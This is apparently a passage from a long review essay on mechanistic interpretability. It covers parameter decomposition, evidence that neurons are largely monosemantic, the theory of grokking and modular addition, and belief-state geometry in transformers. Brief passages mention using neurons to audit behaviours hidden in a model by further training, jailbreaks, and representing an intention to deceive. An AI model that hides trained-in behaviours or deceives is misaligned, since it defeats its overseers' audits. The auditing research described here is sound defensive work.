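Lee Sharkey, in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (June 2025), described these failures as a crisis in Kuhn's sense. He argued that interpretability had inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of the mind through artificial neural networks, though many of his colleagues would have said the field was too young to have one. It took from them the ideas that networks represent things, that one representation can be spread over many neurons, and that several representations can overlap. It also took their standard for a worthwhile result. In 2021, for example, interpretability researchers published a Donald Trump neuron, much as neuroscientists had earlier published a Jennifer Aniston neuron.

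Within this paradigm Sharkey distinguishes two waves. From about 2012 to 2021, researchers showed that networks contain recognisable structure, until polysemantic neurons brought them to a halt. From 2022 they worked with sparse dictionaries. By 2025 that work had accumulated problems it could not solve with its own concepts. Besides the trouble with dictionary size, he lists the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature, and the lack of any explanation within this approach for why features form shapes. (The circle of months has since acquired an explanation, but it came from the statistics of language and not from dictionaries.)

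The disagreement over the word "paradigm" is smaller than it sounds. Sharkey conceded that the field may well be pre-paradigmatic if it is seen as a branch of machine learning. A commenter asked what else to call a field with no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter. Adam Shai, a researcher who works on the geometry of networks' internal states, suspected that most people meant this by "pre-paradigmatic" anyway, and asked what anyone should do differently as a result. Sharkey wasn't sure that anything followed. He thought that knowing more neuroscience might have saved the field some time, but not much.

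The history of the dictionaries supports him on one point, because Anthropic's catalogues started from a theory. Anthropic's researchers assumed that a network's basic units are sparse directions in its activations, and a method that looks for sparse directions will find some whether or not that assumption is true. Heap and colleagues found that even networks with random weights yield features with respectable interpretability scores.

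### Taking apart the weights

Sharkey's proposed solution is parameter decomposition, which he developed with colleagues at Goodfire. It splits a network's weights into components, whereas sparse autoencoders split its activations. The components must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

A two-by-two table of weights shows the idea. Its rows are (3, 1) and (1, 3), and it is the sum of two simpler tables:

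| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights W | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Component P₁ | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Component P₂ | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

For the input (1, 1), W gives (4, 4). P₁ alone gives the same answer and P₂ gives (0, 0), so deleting P₂ changes nothing. For the input (1, −1), P₂ gives the whole answer, (2, −2), and P₁ gives (0, 0). If the network only receives inputs of these two kinds, P₁ and P₂ are good candidates for its mechanisms, although neither corresponds to a single weight or neuron. In a language model, one component might store the fact that the sky is blue, and a researcher should be able to remove that component on any text where that fact is irrelevant.

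Sharkey then defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. He expects this to solve several of the old problems. The components must add up to the original weights, which limits how finely one can split them and ensures that no part of the network is left out. The guarantee that nothing is left out is weaker than it sounds, because a component can contain everything that the method failed to separate.

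Shai doubted that parameter decomposition was a new idea. He copied Sharkey's paragraph about features and mechanisms, replaced "parameter decomposition" with "activation decomposition", defined a mechanism as a circuit of decomposed activations, and found that it read just as well. If the existing approach already breaks activations into parts and uses interventions to check that they matter, he asked, why is breaking up the weights so different? He also thought that neuroscience had made slow progress because it lacked the right framework, and not only because brains are hard to experiment on. Sharkey replied that he had never called parameter decomposition a new paradigm, and that it resembles the older work because he designed it to fix that work's problems. His one answer to Shai's rewritten paragraph is that an autoencoder may use as many directions as its maker likes and leave some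 of the activation unexplained, while weight components have to add up exactly to the original weights.

In 2025 this was mostly theory, with tests on toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), also from Goodfire, extends it to a whole language model trained on ordinary text. Earlier versions of the method removed supposedly unnecessary components at random and could miss a combination that mattered, so this version searches for the combination whose removal does the most damage. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) tried decompositions on two larger open models, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen-3-8b. Leaving out two of the terms the Goodfire method had added to training made the components easier to interpret, but slightly less varied and harder to edit independently. By late 2026, researchers could decompose the weights of real language models, but didn't yet know which version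 of the method finds the network's mechanisms, or whether fully independent components exist.

### Back to the neurons

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, noticed that in the Goodfire results, the method found fewer active components in the MLP layers than those layers have neurons. If the network had packed in more mechanisms than it had neurons, one would expect more components than neurons.

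By then Nick Cammarata had already started a public argument over neurons with an essay in October 2026. He had helped to find the polysemantic neurons that turned the field towards dictionaries, and in the essay he says that he and his colleagues misread them. He says the neuron for cat faces and car fronts was responding to a V shape that both have. In 2020 he and Chris Olah had published a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, which they took to be superposition. Cammarata now points out that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons to recover the car feature. It was the only such circuit they showed and, he says, the only one he ever saw.

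He also retrained InceptionV1, the image model in which they had found it, keeping the data and size the same but adding architectural improvements that engineers have since made for other reasons. In the last layer, 99–100% of the new version's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had one neuron for cars in general, where a larger network had several for particular kinds, but they did not combine unrelated things in one neuron. He thinks most neurons that still look polysemantic got that way by extending to related cases. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

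For language models, Cammarata gives figures from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these half-neurons had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, and the new ones depend on how weak an activation can be and still count. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* activates most strongly for the ship, but more weakly for things like other voyages and steam engines.

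Tigges and colleagues followed in November with more careful measurements on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each pass, the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. AI agents then ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. Given only that description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also predict the neuron's strong activations, token by token, well enough to repair 73% of the repairable damage done by removing the neuron.

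Goodfire has a commercial interest in good news about interpretability, and according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI has discussed buying the company or partnering with it. But other researchers had been reaching similar conclusions. Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, complained that recent work on circuits had never properly compared dictionaries with plain neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski made that comparison and found that, in the later layers of the models they studied, roughly half or more of the transcoders' activity came from features that nearly duplicate a single neuron. These features were also the most likely to reappear when they trained the dictionary again. Keeping only a model's strongest neurons and adding a small trained correction also preserved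 the model's predictions better than the transcoders did. These results are hard to reconcile with the 82% in Claude 3 Sonnet. Part of the difference may be that Templeton and colleagues studied the residual stream, which mixes the output of many layers.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model makes the model more likely to say "John" on questions about both a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and the fourth Gospel (John the Evangelist). Judged only by what activates it, this neuron would look like a clear case of polysemanticity. In the paper's samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

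Dictionaries still have some advantages over neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and found that the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 76% of cases, while the best neuron almost never was. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as features when strongly active, but harder to interpret when moderately active. In early layers, few transcoder features matched neurons. This fits *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), which reported that early layers represent many features with combinations of neurons. Linsefors still expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where every layer has to share the same space. If that is right, the superposition hypothesis was wrong mainly about neurons, which it was invented to explain.

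### How far the new measurements go

Bushnaq warned that a small rise in prediction error may hide a large loss in autoencoders, and the same applies to the 2.9% rise in Goodfire's experiment. The 92.2% figure also leaves out an expert that is active on every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) included that expert and found that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 8%. It also measured how many neurons 23 open models need if the error may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to 286,000. Each neuron may have a short description, but nobody could read 286,000 descriptions to understand what the model does with one word. Arora and colleagues had met the same difficulty in single circuits and wanted a principled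 way to group neurons.

The sceptics said something similar in October. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Potts's comment is too harsh given the November measurements, which came later. Better descriptions of single neurons hardly affect Hilton's point, which is about how much remains to be explained.

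Neurons are practical for safety work because nobody has to train a dictionary first. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used them to steer open models about as well as trained methods do, and to help an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model by further training. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as the autoencoder features had. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters asks whether Goodfire's descriptions would hold on gibberish, on jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards) or on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. A neuron might behave differently on these inputs than on ordinary text, and a safety team would most need its description to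 be right there.

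## Modular addition, from one dissected network to a general explanation

Nobody has a list of the features that a language model contains, so it is hard to check whether a dictionary or a set of neuron descriptions is correct. Small networks trained on arithmetic avoid this problem, because people understand the task completely. In 2022 researchers analyzed one such network in detail, and theorists have since derived many of the findings from general principles.

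### The task and the late jump

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. On a clock, p is 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In January 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small networks learn such tasks in a strange way, which they called grokking. A network first memorises its training examples and fails on all others. Long afterwards, with no change to the data, it starts to answer the others correctly.

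Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds pairs of numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs. It soon answered those pairs perfectly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. This later improvement happened only when they used weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, or another method that favours small weights.

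### Addition on a circle

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding angles. It does this at several frequencies at once. At frequency k, each step from one number to the next is k/p of a full turn, so the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Turn each input into the cosine and sine of its angle.
2. Combine these with the identities cos(x+y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x+y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y, which give the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b.
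3. Score each possible answer c by how close its angle is to that one, and add up the scores over the frequencies:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. The sum is 9, so the right answer is 2. At frequency 1, the number 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and the number 4 has cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The identities give

cosine: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

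sine: (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

which is the position of 2 on the circle. Nothing in the calculation divided by 7, because going past a full turn removes the 7 automatically. For the right answer, a + b − c is 7, a whole number of turns at every frequency. For the wrong answer 3 it is 6:

| Frequency k | Score of 2 (right) | Score of 3 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.22 |
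| 3 | 1 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 3 | −0.50 |

Every other wrong answer gets the same three numbers in a different order, so it also scores −0.50. One frequency would be enough in principle, but with p = 113 the best wrong answers would score 0.998, only slightly below the right answer's 1. Adding frequencies widens the gap, because a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency usually scores low at another.

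### Evidence for the algorithm, and what it revealed about training

The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues first noticed regular waves in the weights and activations, then tested whether the formula accounted for the network's behaviour. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the scores the network gave to every possible answer for every pair of inputs. A simple expression in the sines and cosines of one frequency described 433 of the network's 512 neurons well. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network perform much worse. Removing everything except the five reduced its error by 70%, so most of the unexplained part was harmful noise.

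They could then study the long wait before the jump. Using copies of the network saved throughout training, they measured its error when it could use only the five frequencies, and its error on the training pairs when it could use everything except those frequencies. From about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, the first error fell and the second rose, although accuracy on new pairs did not improve. The network was gradually replacing its memorised answers with the circular algorithm. Accuracy on new pairs jumped later, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers.

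*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studies simpler networks trained with so many wrong labels that they never generalise. Their weights form nearly square waves instead of smooth ones, but the positions of those waves still follow the rule for adding angles. Idealised networks built from these positions alone reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 0.40% for the original networks.

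A safety team would like a warning of this kind before a model suddenly gains an ability. But Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier copies of the network. Nanda and colleagues had to know the five frequencies before they could track them, and they say they could not have predicted when the jump would come. Vikrant Varma and colleagues were able to predict more with a simple account in which weight decay favours whichever circuit needs smaller weights. They predicted that a network that had grokked could lose the ability again and that other networks would grok only partway, and experiments confirmed both predictions.

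### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change in the network can produce a different algorithm. They trained two small transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. The other had constant attention, which made it hard for the network to multiply its two inputs. It also placed the numbers on circles, but it took the midpoint between the two inputs' positions.

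With p = 7, the pairs 5 and 4, 1 and 1, 0 and 2, and 3 and 6 all sum to 2, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre of the circle. Each answer has its own line. The network only has to find the line nearest to the midpoint, much like finding which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on. The trouble comes when the two inputs are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the lines meet. The scores show this weakness:

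clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

At frequency 1, the right answer to 5 + 4 scores 0.90 in the pizza and the right answer to 5 + 2 scores only 0.22, while both score 1 in the clock. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one of the second network's circles, the network got 33% of the pairs right and failed completely when the inputs were certain distances apart. With three circles it got 91% right, because inputs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another.

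The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in this network's scores, and the clock formula about 75%. A researcher who had tried only the clock formula might have considered 75% a decent fit and attributed the rest to noise. Researchers could not tell from the circles alone which algorithm the network used, because both algorithms start from them. As Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, the networks switched sharply from one algorithm to the other. Many ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and some arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves.

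### Two accounts of how networks multiply shuffles

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of operations that can be carried out one after another and undone. Its operations are rotations of a circle. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form another group, in which the result of two shuffles can depend on their order. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to predict which single shuffle has the same effect as two in succession.

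Mathematicians can represent a group by assigning a matrix to each operation, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the two operations in succession. Some representations, called irreducible, cannot be split into smaller ones. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks look up the matrices for the two shuffles, multiply them, and compare the product with the matrix for each possible answer. For rotations, the matrices contain sines and cosines, and the procedure becomes the clock. In their main network, two irreducible representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores. Chughtai and colleagues also used these networks to test universality. All of them seemed to use the same general method, but which representations they learned, and in what order, varied with the random start.

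Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and found no matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case that tracks whether a shuffle is odd or even. They thought the neurons were following individual cards. One neuron, for example, helps to work out whether the two shuffles together take a card from the fifth place to the first. The earlier shuffle moves that card to some place m, and the later one moves whatever is in place n to the first. The neuron adds one number that depends on m and another that depends on n:

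| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number for m | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number for n | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The total is zero exactly when m and n are the same, so if the neuron fires, they must differ. With 25 such questions, one for each pair of places, a network can identify any shuffle of five cards. Stander and colleagues found this kind of pattern in nearly all the neurons of 228 networks. They argued that most of the evidence for the matrix account also fitted theirs, and that one of their experiments fitted only theirs. When they replaced the neurons' usual rule, which sets negative totals to zero, with one that drops the minus sign, the networks' error fell. This makes sense if all that matters is whether the total is zero.

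*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) showed that both teams had described real properties of the same neurons. One irreducible representation of the shuffles acts on five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. Its matrices rearrange those points exactly as the shuffles rearrange the cards, so following a card is equivalent to applying a matrix to a point. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights have this structure if and only if they have the properties both earlier teams reported. They also worked out how the neurons fit together, which neither earlier team had done.

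The new account explained why networks learned one representation much more often than another of the same dimension, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The first representation acts on a set of five points, so a complete circuit for it needs 5² = 25 neurons. The smallest such set for the second has ten points, so its circuit needs 10² = 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues turned each explanation into a calculation that guarantees a minimum accuracy without testing every input. Among 100 networks trained on five-card shuffles, their own explanation guaranteed close to 100% accuracy for only about half and nothing for the others. The card-following account alone guaranteed nothing for any of them, perhaps partly because the calculation built from it was too cautious. Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the card-following account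 could not be right, and got results in the same direction. Passing those interventions was therefore only weak evidence for the account, although failing them could have shown it was wrong.

### Why training produces sines and cosines

The dissections did not explain why a network should use one frequency per neuron. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) showed that the task alone does not require this, by constructing a network that answers every pair correctly with neurons that mix frequencies. They derived the one-frequency pattern from a general principle about training.

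The principle concerns the margin, the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong one, taken on the input pair where this gap is smallest. Doubling all the weights would increase the margin without improving the network, so the comparison is between networks whose weights have the same total size. An earlier theorem states that, as the penalty on large weights becomes very small, the margin of the network with the lowest penalised error approaches the largest possible. This turns a question about training into the geometric question of which weights of a given size give the largest margin.

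Morwani and colleagues answered it for networks with one hidden layer, in which each neuron squares its input and adds

(uₐ + v_b)² × w_c

to the score of answer c. The u and v are the neuron's weights for the two inputs, and w its weights for the outputs. Squaring produces the term 2uₐv_b, which supplies the multiplication that the clock needs. On average, the neuron raises the right answer above the wrong ones by an amount proportional to

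Σⱼ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j)

where û(j) measures how much of frequency j the weights u contain, and likewise for v and w. Because each term multiplies three strengths, spreading them out is wasteful. Suppose the squares of all the strengths must add up to 1. If the neuron uses one frequency, each of the three strengths is 0.58 and their product is 0.19. If it divides itself evenly between two frequencies, each strength is 0.41 and the two products add up to only 0.14. The best neurons therefore use one frequency each.

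The network as a whole should use all the frequencies. In the example with p = 7, putting everything into frequency 1 gives the right answer a score of 1 and the best wrong answer 0.62, a gap of 0.38. Dividing the same total equally among three frequencies gives scores of 1 and −0.17, a gap of 1.17.

Morwani and colleagues proved that any network with the largest margin has this form, provided it has at least 4(p − 1) neurons. They also calculated the margin exactly:

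√(2/27) / (√p × (p − 1))

The networks they trained came close to this value. Nobody could have obtained the value by dissecting a network, because dissection can describe the network that training found but cannot show that no better one exists. A similar theorem covers groups such as the shuffles of five cards, where every neuron should use a single irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed.

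The theorem does not describe the network that started the research, which was trained by Nanda and colleagues. Under the theorem, all 56 frequencies should appear for p = 113, but that network used five. This does not contradict the proof, because the network had attention and its neurons and weight penalty were of a different kind, but it leaves the five frequencies unexplained. When Morwani and colleagues trained a simpler network with the more usual neurons and penalty, about 90% of a typical neuron's strength was in one frequency.

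### In what order, and how fast

A theorem about the best possible network doesn't explain how training gets there. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) analysed training itself, again for neurons that square their input, assuming that all the weights start very close to zero. At first every neuron is too weak to affect the output, and each one slowly turns towards whatever pattern best matches the remaining error. The neurons that match best also grow fastest. The error drops sharply when the first of them become large enough to affect the output. The rest then turn towards the error that is left, and the process repeats, so the error falls in steps.

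For modular addition, they could calculate the steps in advance from the way the inputs are written as lists of numbers. In one experiment with p = 20, they built these lists from three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network should learn the strongest first, and the error that remains after each step is the sum of the squares of the unlearned strengths, divided by p:

| Learned so far | Predicted error |
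|---|---|
| Nothing | (100 + 25 + 6.25)/20 = 6.56 |
| First wave | (25 + 6.25)/20 = 1.56 |
| First two waves | 6.25/20 = 0.31 |
| All three | 0 |

The theory also gives a minimum wait before each drop. Other things being equal, this minimum is eight times as long for a wave half as strong. Training closely followed the predicted plateaus and drops. Theorists could therefore predict when this network would change, which Nanda and colleagues had been unable to do for theirs, though this network was much simpler and was trained on every pair.

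In most earlier experiments, including that of Nanda and colleagues, the input lists contain every frequency equally strongly, so this theory gives no reason to expect the network to learn one before another. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) suggests that their initial sizes and how well their waves happen to line up determine which one outgrows the others. This fits what Chughtai and colleagues saw in larger groups, where the choice of representations looked arbitrary.

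*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory from two operations to a sequence of any length, in any finite group. A network with one hidden layer still learns one irreducible representation at a time, in an order set by the input lists, but the number of neurons it needs roughly doubles with every operation added. For eight operations, it needs on the order of 2⁸ = 256 neurons multiplied by a factor that depends on the group. A network that reads the operations one at a time needs eight steps, and a deeper network can combine neighbouring pairs in three layers. The researchers built the deeper networks by hand to show that these short cuts exist. A case study of a network that combines two operations would not reveal how these requirements grow with the length of the sequence.

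*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026) still regards the main question as only partly answered. It objects that an earlier analysis presupposed the relevance of waves by starting with the weights written as sums of waves, and it tries to derive the waves from the training data instead. The objection has less force against the margin proof. Any list of p numbers can be written as a sum of waves, so writing the weights that way assumes nothing about the network. But Morwani and colleagues thought to try this after others had found waves in trained networks.

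### Weekdays and months in real language models

Theorists followed a similar path with a structure found in ordinary language models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues reported that models such as Mistral 7B represent the weekdays and the months as circles. Phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday.

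In February 2026 Karkada and colleagues derived the circles from a symmetry in word statistics. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), which attributes the arrangement to correlations between words, reports that the months also rise and fall in a third dimension, consistent with the ripples in Karkada and colleagues' formula. Storan and colleagues generalised the derivation in October. If the statistics of a family of words have the symmetry of some group, the words' coordinates are entries of that group's irreducible representations, the same mathematics that appears in the shuffling networks. Some of the same people worked on both problems. Karkada co-wrote *Alternating Gradient Flows*, and Nina Miolane co-wrote that paper, the work on sequences and the generalisation.

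The two kinds of circle have different causes, however. In modular addition, the network needs the circle to calculate the answer. In a language model, the circle can arise from word statistics whether or not the model uses it, and Gupta and colleagues cite work in which a model represents a cyclic concept as a circle but does the calculation in another way. Their own tests also changed the interpretation of the small shifts that Engels and colleagues had seen between the days. The shifts are real, but 99.8% of the variation due to clock time lies outside the plane of the circle. When Gupta and colleagues moved an activation steadily around the circle in an early layer, the model's output changed in steps, staying almost constant near each day and changing quickly in between.

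### How long it took, and whether a toy task is fair evidence

Nanda and Lieberum first described the circular algorithm in August 2022, in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. The margin proof followed 15 months later, in November 2023, and the theory of the order in which frequencies appear took nearly three years, until June 2025. For the weekdays and months, the derivation came 21 months after the report of May 2024. These gaps are very short compared with the 124 years from Linnaeus to Darwin, but they come from two successes, and nobody has counted the observations that theorists tried and failed to explain.

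Modular addition was an unusually easy target for theory because its data are perfectly symmetric, and mathematicians had worked out how to analyse such symmetry long before anyone trained a neural network. Simon and colleagues defend studying simple, solvable cases by comparing them to the hydrogen atom, from which physicists learned methods that they later used on harder problems. Work on modular addition gives this comparison some support. Marchetti and colleagues note that other researchers have found similar waves in large language models that do arithmetic, and the step from shuffles to months reused the mathematics on real text. But the proofs cover networks with one hidden layer or simple word embeddings, and Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by recalling how the last digits combine, a method that differs from both the clock and pizza algorithms.

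The disputes are better evidence about large models than the proofs are. Stander and colleagues studied networks with 128 neurons, could check all 14,400 possible inputs, and knew the relevant mathematics. They still disagreed with another competent team about what the networks were doing, and the account that reconciled them covered only about half the networks it was tested on. People who dissect a language model have none of those advantages, so they should expect at least as much trouble. The theorists' success is less certain to carry over, because they needed a symmetry to start from. Ordinary text has one for months and places, but it isn't clear what symmetry would let anyone derive how a model represents an intention to deceive.

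## Belief-state geometry, a structure predicted before it was observed

In modular addition and the months of the year, theorists explained patterns that other people had already found. The case for starting from theory is stronger if researchers can work out what a network should contain before they look. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) derived an intricate shape on paper and then found it in a small transformer. Adam Shai, in a comment on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, blamed neuroscience's slow progress on the lack of a framework. He took his own framework from computational mechanics, which began as a study of how well anyone can predict a chaotic system.

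### Keeping track of a hidden state

Suppose a machine has two internal states, A and B, and prints a 0 or a 1 at each step. In state A it prints 0 with probability 0.8, and in state B with probability 0.2. After printing, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. This machine is a hidden Markov model. An observer knows its rules but sees only the symbols it prints.

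To predict the next symbol as well as possible, the observer has to keep a probability for each state and update both after every symbol. This pair of probabilities is the observer's belief state. If η is the current belief and x is the symbol that has just appeared, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

Each symbol has its own table T⁽ˣ⁾, which gives the probability that the machine prints x and moves to a given state:

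| | 0, then A | 0, then B | 1, then A | 1, then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| From B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

The observer starts with the belief (0.5, 0.5) and sees a 0:

A: 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.37

B: 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.13

These add up to 0.5, the probability of seeing a 0. Dividing by it gives the new belief, (0.74, 0.26). Then a 1 appears:

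A: 0.74 × 0.18 + 0.26 × 0.08 = 0.154

B: 0.74 × 0.02 + 0.26 × 0.72 = 0.202

Dividing by the sum, 0.356, gives (0.43, 0.57). The observer has seen one 0 and one 1, but B is now more likely because the 1 is more recent. If the symbols had come in the opposite order, A would be more likely.

The machine has only two states, but the observer may pass through many different beliefs about which one it is in. Beliefs about two states lie on a line, and beliefs about three lie in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Each symbol's update moves the triangle into a smaller part of itself. Repeating the updates in every possible order can produce a fractal of beliefs, with copies of the pattern nested inside one another.

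Shai and colleagues reasoned that a network trained to predict the symbols should contain these beliefs, arranged in the same shape. The theory did not guarantee this, so the experiment could have failed. An earlier theorem implies that an ideal recurrent network must retain the information in the beliefs, but its consequences for transformers are less clear. The theorem also does not require the network to store the beliefs in a form a linear map can read. One researcher set a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicted a process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

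### The fractal in the activations

The first test used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and prints A, B or C. It stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. Each state has its own symbol, which the process prints 85% of the time when it is in that state. The transformer had four layers, with 64 activations in the residual stream at each position, and took up to ten symbols as input. Its training data contained only the symbols, not the states or the beliefs.

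For every possible input, Shai and colleagues calculated the ideal belief b and recorded the activations a after the last layer. They then used linear regression to find the table W and the constants c that gave the best fit to

b ≈ Wa + c

Such a map can rotate, stretch and flatten the cloud of activations, but can't bend it. The flattened cloud reproduced the predicted fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The shape appeared gradually during training, and the error fell as the network's predictions improved. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

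Shuffling does not show whether a probe would do just as well on an untrained network, a problem that also affected the film-review probes on BERT. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested for this with small transformers trained on a four-state process. Probes recovered the beliefs with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.78 to 0.93, but probes on an untrained transformer did about as well, and so did probes that used only the last four symbols. The Mess3 result is more secure because the fractal was absent at the start of training.

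Shai and colleagues also tested the less obvious prediction that a network trained to predict only the next symbol should still represent two beliefs differently if they give the same probabilities for that symbol but different ones for later symbols. Their second process prints two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who has just seen a complete group of three and an observer who has seen one bit of a new group both expect 0 or 1 with equal probability. The network should distinguish these beliefs because only the second observer needs to remember the last bit, which helps determine the third bit of the group.

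The process has 36 distinct beliefs. Distances between them in the network matched the distances in the theory (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched differences in next-symbol probabilities (R² = 0.31). However, the researchers could not find the shape in any single layer, only in the joined activations of all the layers. The theory allows for this, since the last layer only has to produce the next symbol, but it doesn't specify where the beliefs should be. A regression on all the layers also has more inputs, which made this test easier to pass.

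### How attention computes the beliefs

An ideal observer updates the belief one symbol at a time, while a transformer's attention looks at all the earlier symbols at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer gets around this on Mess3. Attention starts from the long-run probability of each state and adds a separate correction for each symbol:

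partial belief = π + Σₛ [P(current state | symbol at position s) − π]

Here π is the long-run probability of each state, one third. If the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x, a symbol's correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x for every step back. For x = 0.15 the factor is 0.55, so symbols one, two and three steps back get relative weights of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17. The attention weights followed this pattern closely.

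Adding the corrections produces a different fractal from the ideal one, and the activations between the attention and the MLP had this different shape. The researchers found it by plotting the activations along their main directions of variation, so the result didn't depend on a regression towards the expected answer. The MLP then bends this shape into the ideal fractal, but the researchers did not derive how.

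When x is more than one third, 1 − 3x is negative. For x = 0.45 it is −0.35, so a symbol one step back counts against its state and a symbol two steps back counts in favour of it. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head should not be able to produce these alternating signs. A transformer with one head did perform worse, and adding a second fixed the problem, with one head handling the positive corrections and the other the negative ones.

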